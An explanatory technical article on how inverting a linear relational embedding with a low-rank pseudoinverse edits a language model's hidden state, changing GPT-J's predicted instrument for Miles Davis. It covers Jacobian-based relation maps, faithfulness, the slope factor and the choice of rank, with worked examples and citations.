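# Changing a subject's predicted attribute by inverting a low-rank linear relational embedding

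## What the edit does and the concepts it rests on

To complete a sentence about a person, a language model has to map the person's name to a fact about them. For many kinds of fact, a single linear function approximates this step well, and inverting the function provides a way to change the fact the model predicts. For example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Adding one suitable vector to one of its internal states while it processes the name changes the next word to "guitar".

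Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues introduced this edit in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They used it mainly to test whether the linear function describes a computation that the model really uses. When they let GPT-J continue writing past the changed word, "trumpet in his band" became "guitar live with his band". Their experiments cover GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, which are now old and small models, the newest dating from early 2023. Later work has applied parts of the method to newer models.

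### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a name like Pietro Mennea can split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers (28 in GPT-J). A hidden state is the vector at a given token after a given layer.

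Each layer updates a hidden state by adding two vectors to it. One comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. The other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. In GPT-J, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the decoder head converts the hidden state at the prompt's last token into one score per vocabulary token. The token with the highest score is the model's prediction. If an attribute is several tokens long, this prediction gives only the first. Hernandez and colleagues count an answer as right when the predicted token matches the attribute's first token (first-token scoring).

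Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The edit involves two hidden states. The subject state, s, is the vector at the last token of the subject's name after a chosen intermediate layer. The object state, o, is the final-layer vector from which the decoder head predicts the first token of the object. In the running example, s is the state at "Davis" and o is the state at "the".

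### Why the last token of the name matters

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "Miles" cannot contain anything about "Davis". Within the name, only the state at the last token can draw on all of it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the decoder head to this state at each layer, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rises through the layers to almost 50%. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's state after layer 22 gives "piano", "composition" and "violin", although the prompt contained only his name. This build-up of facts is called enrichment.

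The last token of the prompt receives information about the relation separately from information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted attribute fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers. So the last token first takes in the relation, and then attention extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject state. An edit to s has to be made before this extraction.

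Direct interventions on the hidden state also point to the last subject token. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the subject's tokens in 1,000 factual prompts, which cut GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored a single clean hidden state and left the rest corrupted. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half the loss.

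In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs contribute most at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues had found, but in models built on Qwen, early attention contributes more. This difference matters less here than it does for methods that rewrite the MLPs, because the edit changes the whole hidden state, whichever component produced it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site at the last subject token in four models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Such models usually let every token attend to every other, so attention restricted to earlier tokens cannot be the whole reason for the site.

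### The relation map and its faithfulness

Between the subject state and the object state lies everything that the remaining layers do with the prompt. Call this computation F, so that o = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text. F is highly non-linear. The claim of Hernandez and colleagues is that for a fixed relation one can often replace it by

LRE(s) = βWs + b

which is the relation map (the abbreviation stands for linear relational embedding). W is a matrix of derivatives of the object state with respect to the subject state, averaged over a few example subjects. The vector b is a constant, and the slope factor β is a number above 1 that makes up for W underestimating how much the output changes. One map has to serve the whole relation. The same W, b and β must send Miles Davis to the trumpet, Carol Jantsch to the tuba and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

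The two terms contribute different information, as shown by an experiment on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and estimated one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries, and still did so for 12 when its βWs term was replaced with the one from the largest-city map. The constant alone gave no correct capitals. The constant therefore seems to specify the kind of answer, while βWs supplies the information specific to the country.

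Faithfulness measures how good the approximation is. It is the share of subjects for which applying the decoder head to βWs + b gives the same top token as the full model. A map that reproduces a model's mistake counts as faithful, because the comparison is with the model's own output rather than the correct answer.

For instruments on GPT-J, faithfulness averages 59%. The data contain only six instruments, so picking one at random would give about 17%. Across all their relations, Hernandez and colleagues found values from 6% for company CEOs to 98% for comparative adjectives, with almost half above 60%. The spread is also wide in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored, so these figures may be slightly too high.

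### From learned relations to relations read off a transformer

Relations were represented as matrices before transformers existed. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the two gives a vector near that of the related concept. For arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9, the digits can sit on a circle and "+3" can be a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4 to 7. Their program learned an equivalent arrangement by adjusting the vectors and matrices together by gradient ascent. On two family trees with 112 facts, it needed only three dimensions and answered correctly even for 12 facts held out of training. Paccanaro and Hinton built the linear structure into their model, whereas Hernandez and colleagues looked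 for it in transformers trained only to predict the next token. They computed W and b from the transformer's own derivatives instead of fitting a map by training. The constant b, which the original scheme lacked, may not always be needed. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that multiplying by the averaged derivatives alone does nearly as well for relations between word forms.

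In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) consider the derivative-based estimate crude and return to training, fitting a linear probe to the model's output probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B they found linear structure that the derivative-based estimate had missed, mostly for properties of whole sentences such as tense. A low faithfulness score can therefore come from a poor estimate as well as from non-linearity in the model. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers an early theory, which predicts that in a single-layer transformer a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation as a component that a linear map can extract.

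### Activation patching, and why this is not a change to the weights

A faithful map could predict GPT-J's answers from s even if the later layers did not use the part of s that W picks up. Testing whether they use it requires changing s and observing the output.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a state saved from another. In the usual form, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt such as "The Louvre is in" and saves its hidden states. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one of its states with a saved one, and checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. These two differ only in the landmark, so the patch tests for information about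 the landmark, whereas a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for the language. If the answer switches, the patched state was enough to produce the new answer in the old context, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in its introduction for non-experts. This doesn't show that the state was necessary, because the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

The Miles Davis edit is a patch that inserts a computed state rather than a recorded one. In full substitution, an experimenter would record the subject state of Cat Stevens, for whom GPT-J predicts "guitar", and replace Miles Davis's state with it. The edit instead replaces Miles Davis's state s with s + Δs, where Δs comes from inverting the relation map. If the map is accurate, s + Δs should be close to Cat Stevens's state and have the same effect.

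The edit doesn't change the model's weights. It lasts for one forward pass (one run of the prompt through the layers), and without it the same prompt yields "trumpet" again. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from Meng and colleagues, also targets the last subject token but rewrites the weights of one MLP. If ROME edits a model to associate the Space Needle with Paris, that association remains for every later prompt until someone reverses the change.

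### The relations dataset

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations in four categories, each relation with a list of subject–object pairs and a prompt template such as "[subject] plays the". Of the factual relations, six come from Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the relations in the other three categories themselves.

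| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J answers correctly | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country and its capital |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit and its outside colour |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | verb and its past tense |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation and assumed gender |

They test only on pairs that the model already answers correctly, about half of the total for GPT-J. The edit needs this filter because it takes its target from a second subject. If GPT-J predicts that Cat Stevens plays the piano, he can't serve as the source for "guitar". The share of pairs that remain varies widely between relations. On average, about 238 of 513 musicians remain, but only about 183 of 994 people paired with their mothers do. Results for the mother relation therefore describe an unusual minority of people, presumably the famous ones.

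Rohweder and colleagues found two further weaknesses in the data. First, some objects share their first token, such as the 29 of 69 universities that begin with "University", so first-token scoring cannot tell them apart. Second, the model associates some names with the wrong person. In OLMo-3-7B, the subject state of the actor Barry Sobel evokes "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better. The instrument relation avoids the first problem because its six objects have different first tokens, but it is one of the three relations that Rohweder and colleagues use to illustrate the second.

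### The procedure in order

1. Choose a relation and a prompt template, and keep the subjects for which the model predicts the correct object.
2. Estimate W and b from a handful of these subjects (Hernandez and colleagues use eight), and choose β to correct the slope.
3. Run the prompt for the subject to be edited, here Miles Davis. Record the subject state s after the chosen layer and the object state o at the end.
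4. Run the same template for a subject who has the target object, here Cat Stevens, and record that object state, o′.
5. Compute the edit Δs from the difference o′ − o, using an inverse of W that keeps only its largest singular values (a low-rank pseudoinverse).
6. Run the Miles Davis prompt again, replace s with s + Δs at the same token and layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
7. Check whether the top token is now the first token of "guitar". Repeat over many pairs of subjects to get the edit success rate, and compare it with the rate for full substitution.

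## Estimating the relation map

Hernandez and colleagues estimate W and b from the model's derivatives at eight example subjects.

### From one tangent to an average

Fix the wording c of the prompt and pick one subject, with subject state s₀. For subject states near s₀, the first-order Taylor expansion replaces F with its tangent:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the matrix of all derivatives of the object state with respect to the subject state. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the j-th number in o changes with the k-th number in s. Multiplying out separates the part that depends on s from the part that does not:

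F(s, c) ≈ Js + b₀, where b₀ = F(s₀, c) − Js₀

A tangent is only sure to be accurate close to the point where it touches. Cat Stevens's state may lie a long way from Miles Davis's, so using one tangent for a whole relation amounts to betting that F is nearly linear across all its subjects. Hernandez and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one subject by averaging over n of them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

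b = mean of (F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The case for averaging starts from the assumption that F(s, c) = Ws + b + ε(s), where ε is a non-linear error. Differentiating with respect to s gives the Jacobian J = W + ε′(s). If ε and ε′ both average to zero over the relation's subjects, then the mean Jacobian is an unbiased estimate of W, and the mean of F − Ws is an unbiased estimate of b. The formula for b subtracts Jᵢsᵢ rather than Wsᵢ, so its estimate is unbiased only if ε′ is also uncorrelated with s. This condition matters for prediction but not for the edit, which does not use b.

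The assumption about ε′ can easily fail. If F is flatter at the states of real subjects than in the space between them, every Jacobian in the average is too small, and adding more examples does not help.

### The procedure with eight examples

1. Draw eight subject–object pairs at random from those the model answers correctly.
2. For each subject, write a prompt that gives the other seven pairs as completed statements and then the template for this subject. The prompt for Miles Davis contains lines such as "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba" and ends with "Miles Davis plays the".
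3. Run the prompt and record the subject state sᵢ and the object state oᵢ.
4. Compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at sᵢ and the constant oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ.
5. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight constants to get b.

The seven demonstrations make GPT-J more likely to name an instrument than to continue the sentence in another plausible way. Hernandez and colleagues repeat the procedure with 24 random draws per relation and report the average.

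Rohweder and colleagues use eight pairs as demonstrations and another eight to compute the derivatives. Keeping the two sets separate is cleaner, but it takes sixteen pairs, which leaves fewer than ten test subjects in the smallest relations.

### Why the slope comes out too small

Transformers apply layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, at many points between s and o, and once more between o and the token scores. Doubling the length of s therefore does not double its effect. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that W can give the right direction of change in o but the wrong size. They could not tell from this whether W gives too large or too small a change, so they measured it.

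For two subject states s₁ and s₂, integrating the true derivative along the straight path between them gives exactly F(s₂) − F(s₁), by the fundamental theorem of line integrals. The mean Jacobian W predicts a change of W(s₂ − s₁). Hernandez and colleagues divided the length of the true change by the component of the predicted change in the same direction. A perfect map would give a ratio of 1. They found ratios of about 2.5 for athletes and their sports, 3.1 for objects and their categories, 4.2 for countries and their capitals, and 4.3 for names and birthplaces.

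These ratios probably overstate the error in the slope. The length of the true change includes movement in directions that W misses, which raises the ratio even if W has the right slope in the directions it does capture. This may be why the slope factor Hernandez and colleagues chose for GPT-J, β = 2.25, is lower than all four ratios.

They tried values of β from 0 to 5, with these results across the 47 relations:

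| β | Mean faithfulness | Correlation between faithfulness and edit success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.30 |
| 1 (no correction) | 43% | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.76 |
| 2.25 | 59% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.71 |

With β = 0 only the constant b remains, so the map gives the same token for every subject. It still agrees with the model 17% of the time, presumably because some relations have only two or three possible objects. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because it gave the highest correlation in the last column. The 0.84 correlation is therefore partly a result of that choice and should not count as independent evidence that the two measures agree.

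In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) independently estimated maps for the same 47 relations on GPT-J, using eight examples for each. They report a mean faithfulness of 41%, close to the figure in the uncorrected row. Their formula for the map has no slope factor, which may explain most of the gap to 59%. They also score against the true object instead of GPT-J's own answer.

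It may seem odd that a change of scale can alter the top token. Rohweder and colleagues explain it by rewriting the map as a sum of two terms:

prediction = mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term, the average object state of the examples, is the same for every subject. For musicians it would be something like an average instrument. Only the second term depends on whether the subject is Miles Davis or Cat Stevens. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map predicts nearly the same instrument for every musician. Even with β = 3 on OLMo-3-7B, the product βWs was only about 0.8 times as long as the constant for two relations about countries, and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for two about athletes.

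The best value of β evidently depends on the relation and the data as well as the model. Hernandez and colleagues fix one value per model, but *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* reports that 7 worked best on one of the same models, GPT-J, with a different set of word pairs. Valer and colleagues tried values up to 5 and chose 5 for three of their four relations on Llama-3.1-8B, so the best value may have been higher. On Gemma-2-2B, their choices ranged from 0.5 to 5. A bad choice lowers faithfulness but does not harm the edit, which Hernandez and colleagues compute without β.

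### How much the examples and the wording matter

For most relations, both faithfulness and edit success level off after about five examples. Hernandez and colleagues used eight because that was the most they could fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. The results depended moderately on which eight they drew. For instruments, the standard deviation of faithfulness across the 24 draws was 10 percentage points.

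The map's constant is more stable than that. Rohweder and colleagues kept βWs fixed and recomputed the constant 500 times from different random sets of eight subjects. Between 10 and 14 of the 22 capitals were correct each time, as were between 21 and 23 of the 24 sports.

The map can be estimated from examples the model answers incorrectly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated maps on OLMo-7B from sets of examples for which the model's answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong, and found no notable difference in average faithfulness or edit success. They could therefore use the same eight examples at every stage of a model's training, including early stages when it gets many facts wrong. The result makes sense if a model does much the same computation when it names the wrong capital as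 when it names the right one, because the Jacobian describes that computation and does not depend on the true answer.

Rewording the prompt changes little either. Hernandez and colleagues tried four versions of the question about capitals, from "The capital of {} is" to "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of", with the country replacing the braces. Faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%, and edit success between 92% and 94%. With three wordings for athletes' sports, faithfulness was 78% to 81% and edit success was 90% each time. Faithfulness varied slightly more for occupations, a harder relation, ranging from 41% to 46%.

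Wording may matter more on some newer models. Valer and colleagues asked models whether a sentence was true, using three pairs of answer words: True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. Changing the pair made no difference on Llama-3.1-8B but made a substantial difference on Gemma-2-2B, especially in early layers. They measured this with their trained probe, so it is only indirect evidence about maps built from Jacobians.

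The subject state can even come from a prompt that states no relation. Hernandez and colleagues estimated maps with the usual demonstrations, then applied them to states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. Faithfulness was similar to that for prompts that state the relation, which fits the idea that the model enriches the subject's state with attributes whether or not the prompt mentions a relation.

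### Other linear maps as predictors

Is the Jacobian worth the trouble, when simpler linear functions exist? Hernandez and colleagues compared the relation map with four alternatives on GPT-J:

- **Identity:** apply the decoder head directly to s, as if the subject state were already the object state.
- **Translation:** add a constant vector to s, namely the average of o − s over the examples.
- **Regression:** fit a linear function from s to o on the same number of examples, eight.
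- **Raw embedding:** estimate a map in the usual way, but from the vector for the subject's last token before the first layer.

The relation map was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. Translation did poorly, which shows that a shift is not enough without the matrix. The raw embedding also did poorly, so the map depends on information that the early layers add to the name, beyond the token's identity.

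Regression should be expected to do worse than the Jacobian at n = 8, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-J's states have 4,096 dimensions, so W contains over 16 million numbers, and eight pairs of states are far too few to determine them. A Jacobian supplies all 16 million from a single example, because it records how o responds to a small change in every direction of s.

With more data, trained maps become strong alternatives to Jacobian maps. Christ and colleagues trained a compact structure that generates the matrices for all 47 relations from shared parts. On the pairs used in training, it reached much higher faithfulness than the separate Jacobian maps, using under a million numbers in total compared with their roughly 788 million. On unseen subjects, in an extended set of 79 relations, the trained maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common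 object.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports stronger results on newer models, using maps trained to predict, from the subject state, the vector that the decoder head uses for the answer's first token. On facts that the models know, from a dataset built on Wikipedia and Wikidata, these maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-14B. Guessing the most common answer would score 14% to 18%. The training objective depends only on the predicted vector's direction, because training with squared error made the predictions shrink. This also makes a slope factor unnecessary.

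A map that predicts better may not produce better edits, because the later layers may not use what training picks up in s. The Jacobian measures how the model responds to changes in s, which is what an edit relies on. However, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also describes successful edits made by inverting trained maps, though only in small single-layer transformers trained on random facts.

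Even a faithful map may capture something broader than its relation. When Christ and colleagues applied each trained map to the subjects of every other relation, several mismatched pairs scored above 70%. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were partly interchangeable. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties such as gender or country.

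### The constant drops out of the edit

If the map is accurate for both Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

and b has gone. The same happens to any other constant. Rohweder and colleagues, for example, multiply the Jacobians inside b by β as well, which shifts every prediction by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. Their map and the original can therefore predict different tokens for the same subject, but both lead to the same edit.

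The edit thus depends only on W, which is a reason to look at maps without the constant b. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* compares maps with and without it on GPT-J. For 14 relations between word forms, Ws alone reached 90% faithfulness and the full map 95%. For the other relations, which cover word meanings and general knowledge, Ws reached 40% and the full map 61%. The contrast was sharper on Llama-7B in a test across several languages. Ws scored 56% and the full map 68% for plurals, but for the colours of things Ws scored 19% and the full map 70%. Adding b to s without the matrix scored 45% for colours.

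For word forms, then, W supplies nearly everything needed to produce the right token, while for colours and many facts the constant supplies much of it. Relying on the constant need not harm an edit. The prompts for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens use the same template, so the model already tends to name an instrument, and the edit only has to change which one. A matrix that gives poor answers by itself may still capture the difference between two musicians well. The morphology experiments cover only prediction, so they don't test this possibility.

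### Computing cost

Neural-network software computes derivatives by backpropagation, and each backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to everything before it. The object state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so a full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes, and eight examples take almost 33,000. With five examples, Valer and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer. Their trained probe took about 40 minutes per relation for all layers together.

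Prediction doesn't require the full matrix. To apply the map to a subject one needs only the vector Ws, which is the average of the eight products Jᵢs. Rohweder and colleagues compute each product with two rounds of differentiation:

1. Take an auxiliary vector v and differentiate the dot product of v and F with respect to the subject state. The result is Jᵀv, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J.
2. Take the dot product of Jᵀv with s and differentiate it with respect to v. The result is Js.

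This takes the same small number of passes regardless of how many dimensions the states have. However, it has to be repeated for every new subject, and it cannot use some of the fastest implementations of attention because they do not support second derivatives.

The edit requires the reverse calculation, finding the change in s that produces a chosen change in o. A Jacobian-vector product only gives the output for a chosen input. The low-rank pseudoinverse gives the input for a chosen output, but the standard algorithm for finding the singular values it needs works on the complete matrix. One also cannot decompose the eight Jacobians separately and average the results, because the singular values of an average are generally not the average of the singular values.

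Iterative algorithms can approximate the largest singular values of W from repeated products with W and its transpose, so in principle an edit could also avoid computing the full matrix. Hernandez and colleagues do compute the full matrix, which they can then reuse for every pair of subjects in the relation.

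## Solving for the edit with a low-rank pseudoinverse

Inverting the relation map on GPT-J means solving 4,096 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. Hernandez and colleagues solve them only approximately, because an exact solution depends most on the parts of W that eight examples determine least accurately.

### Deriving the edit

The relation map gives o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), where the primed states are Cat Stevens's. The edit is the difference s′ − s, so multiplying both sides by the inverse of W gives

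Δs = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Both object states come from real runs of the model, o from the prompt about Miles Davis and o′ from the one about Cat Stevens. The second run also produces s′, so the edit could simply be s′ − s. That would be full substitution, which works however accurate the relation map is, whereas the success of an edit computed from o′ depends on W.

A drawback of taking o′ from a particular guitarist is that the vector depends on more than the word "guitar". It also reflects how confident GPT-J is about Cat Stevens and which instruments it ranks second and third for him. The difference o′ − o includes these details, so the edit targets them too. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) instead uses the same kind of inverse to build one fixed direction per object.

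### The missing factor of 1/β

The edit that Hernandez and colleagues actually use has no 1/β in it. They observed that the edit needs magnifying to work well, so they multiply it by β, which leaves

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

According to their own fitted map, this edit is too large. Applying the map to the edited state gives

βW(s + Δs) + b = o + β(o′ − o)

With β = 2.25, the predicted object state travels from Miles Davis's to Cat Stevens's and then 1.25 times that distance further.

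The edit worked better without the factor 1/β, which is a little puzzling. W underestimates how much the output changes, so inverting it should give edits that are too long, and 1/β is meant to shorten them. Hernandez and colleagues report the better result as an observation and give no figures for the shorter edit. One likely reason is that their approximate inverse produces only part of the intended change, so a longer edit makes up for some of the loss. Another is that the model's other hidden states still carry information about Miles Davis, which the edit has to outweigh.

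An edit can also overshoot and still pass first-token scoring. Suppose "guitar" scores 3 points below "trumpet" for Miles Davis and 3 points above it for Cat Stevens. Ignoring the final normalization, token scores change linearly with the object state, so moving 2.25 times the distance from Miles Davis's object state to Cat Stevens's puts "guitar" 10.5 points ahead. But a third instrument can overtake "guitar" along the way. If "guitar" leads "piano" by 5 points for Miles Davis but by only 1 for Cat Stevens, who plays both, its lead shrinks by 4 points over the full distance. At 2.25 times the distance, "piano" is 4 points ahead and the edit fails.

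In practice, the size of the edit is one more setting to tune. In linear_relational, a Python library for relation maps, edits use the fixed directions mentioned above, scaled by a multiplier that the user has to adjust for each model. The examples in its documentation, *Basic usage*, set the multiplier to 1.0 for an edit at a single layer and to 0.1 for an edit at every layer, because adding the full vector at each layer would overwhelm the rest of the state. In the sweep over β by Hernandez and colleagues, mean edit success on GPT-J stays at 81% throughout because their edits don't use β.

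### What the singular values measure

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the subject state s extends along a unit vector vᵢ, multiplies the result by a number σᵢ, and writes the product along a unit vector uᵢ in the object state. The v vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u vectors, so the pieces do not interfere. The numbers σᵢ, called the singular values, are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) interprets a transformer's Jacobian in the same way, with the v vectors as the directions the model reads and the u vectors as the directions the Jacobian writes.

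The inverse runs every piece in reverse. It measures the wanted change along uᵢ, divides by σᵢ, and writes the result along vᵢ:

W⁻¹ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/σ₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + …

Inverting a matrix involves dividing by its singular values, and dividing by 0.01 makes a number a hundred times larger. When the largest singular value is many times the smallest, the matrix is ill-conditioned, and a small error in the wanted change can become a large error in the solution.

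For GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, an exact inverse does not even exist. Layer normalization in these models subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it, and the later layers read the subject state only after this subtraction. Adding the same number to every entry of s therefore has no effect on the object state, and W has a singular value of exactly zero for that direction. Rounding errors on a computer replace the zero with some tiny number, so the software may return an "inverse" anyway, with one enormous and meaningless component. (LLaMA-13B uses a form of normalization that does not subtract the mean, so this argument does not cover it.)

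### Where the errors come from

A single useless direction would be easy to remove. The larger problem is all the directions with small but non-zero singular values, because real data never fit the linear map exactly. Including the map's non-linear error ε, the difference between the two musicians is

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s) + ε(s′) − ε(s)

Multiplying by W⁻¹ recovers the part that depends on s′ − s, but it also divides each error term's component along uᵢ by σᵢ. Nothing makes the errors smaller in the directions where σᵢ is small, so those directions can dominate the solution. Hernandez and colleagues describe the effect as noisy small singular values washing out the contribution of the meaningful ones.

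W contains errors too. Valer and colleagues list numerical and estimation variability among the drawbacks of Jacobian-based maps. By a standard result in linear algebra, if the estimate of W is off by a matrix E, each singular value can be off by at most the largest singular value of E. That error is small relative to the large singular values, but the small ones may be almost entirely error.

Averaging over subjects creates a further problem that more precise arithmetic would not fix. Suppose that moving s along some direction changes the output by +0.3 per unit for four of the eight example musicians and by −0.3 for the other four. These effects cancel in the mean Jacobian, even though the direction strongly affects GPT-J's output for all eight. So a small singular value can mean either that a direction has little effect on the output or that it has opposite effects for different subjects,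 and a large push along it is a bad idea in both cases.

### Keeping only the largest singular values

The low-rank pseudoinverse leaves these directions out. It has the same form as the inverse but stops after k pieces:

W†ₖ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/σₖ)vₖuₖᵀ

The number k is the rank. Computing an edit with it takes four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of W, once per relation and layer.
2. Subtract Miles Davis's object state from Cat Stevens's to get o′ − o.
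3. Take the dot product of o′ − o with each of u₁ to uₖ, and divide the i-th result by σᵢ. This gives k numbers, c₁ to cₖ.
4. Add up c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ. The sum is Δs.

A new rank needs no new decomposition. Going from rank 100 to rank 102 only adds two terms to the sum in step 4.

### The smallest edit that does the job

Among all the edits that would produce the same result under the relation map, this one is the shortest. To see why, write an arbitrary edit as a combination of all the v vectors:

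Δs = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

W turns the edit c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ into the output change σ₁c₁u₁ + σ₂c₂u₂ + … + σₙcₙuₙ. Matching the wanted change along each uᵢ, for i from 1 to k, requires cᵢ = uᵢ · (o′ − o) / σᵢ. The target therefore fixes the first k coefficients at the values from step 3 and places no condition on the rest. Because the v vectors have unit length and are at right angles, the squared length of the edit is c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ², so the shortest edit has every coefficient after the k-th equal to zero.

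The edit targets only the part of o′ − o that lies along u₁ to uₖ. If most of the difference between a trumpeter and a guitarist lies outside those directions, the edit will fall short however well W describes GPT-J.

The edit also changes only part of the state, leaving its coordinate along every direction after vₖ as it was. Hernandez and colleagues chose rank 198 for instruments on GPT-J, so 3,898 of the state's 4,096 coordinates are unchanged, whereas full substitution would replace them all. This doesn't guarantee that the model's other beliefs about Miles Davis stay the same, because the coordinates come from the SVD of the instrument map, and his birthplace may well depend partly on the 198 that change.

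### A worked example

For example, a map might have only three directions, with singular values 4, 1 and 0.01. The desired output change is 2 along u₁, 1 along u₂ and 0 along u₃. The measured difference between the two object states has an error of 0.05 in each direction, so it is (2.05, 1.05, 0.05). Without the errors, the edit would be (0.5, 1, 0), with a length of 1.1.

| Method | Edit | Length | Output change predicted by W |
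|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse | (0.51, 1.05, 5.00) | 5.1 | (2.05, 1.05, 0.05) |
| Rank 2 | (0.51, 1.05, 0) | 1.2 | (2.05, 1.05, 0) |
| Rank 1 | (0.51, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (2.05, 0, 0) |

The full inverse reproduces the measured difference exactly, including its errors. To match the last 0.05, which is pure error, it moves the subject state 5 units along v₃, which accounts for nearly all of the edit's length. The rank-2 inverse omits the third direction and gives nearly the right edit. The rank-1 inverse omits too much because it also drops the second component, so the edit might lack half of what should distinguish a guitarist from a trumpeter in this toy model.

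If W were exactly right, the long push along v₃ would do no harm, since it would move the output by only 0.05. But suppose the model's true response for Miles Davis in that direction is 0.3 rather than 0.01. The full inverse then moves the output by 1.5 along u₃, where the wanted change was zero. This is larger than the wanted change along u₂. The rank-2 edit doesn't depend on this response.

Dropping the third direction can introduce an error of at most 0.05, the change measured along it, while keeping it can introduce an error of 1.5 or more. This comparison would change if the main difference between the two instruments lay along u₃. Rank 2 would then achieve nothing, and the full inverse would need a very large edit based on an unreliable number.

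Standard software does not prevent this by default. SciPy's pseudoinverse function, *pinv*, discards only singular values below a cut-off based on arithmetic precision. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in single precision, the cut-off is about 0.0005 times the largest singular value. In the example that is 0.002, so the function would keep the third direction and return the full inverse. The default guards against rounding errors, which are far smaller than the errors in an averaged Jacobian. Reproducing the edit therefore requires setting the rank explicitly.

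### How edit success depends on the rank

Hernandez and colleagues measured edit success and faithfulness on GPT-J at different ranks. For faithfulness, they truncated W itself. Both measures rise with rank at first, but beyond a rank of about 256, edit success starts to fall and faithfulness stays level.

The two curves separate because prediction multiplies by the singular values and editing divides by them. In the worked example, adding the third direction back to the map changes a prediction by 0.01 for each unit of s along v₃, which will rarely change the top token. Adding it back to the inverse makes the edit four times as long. A map that keeps all its small singular values can therefore predict well and still give poor edits.

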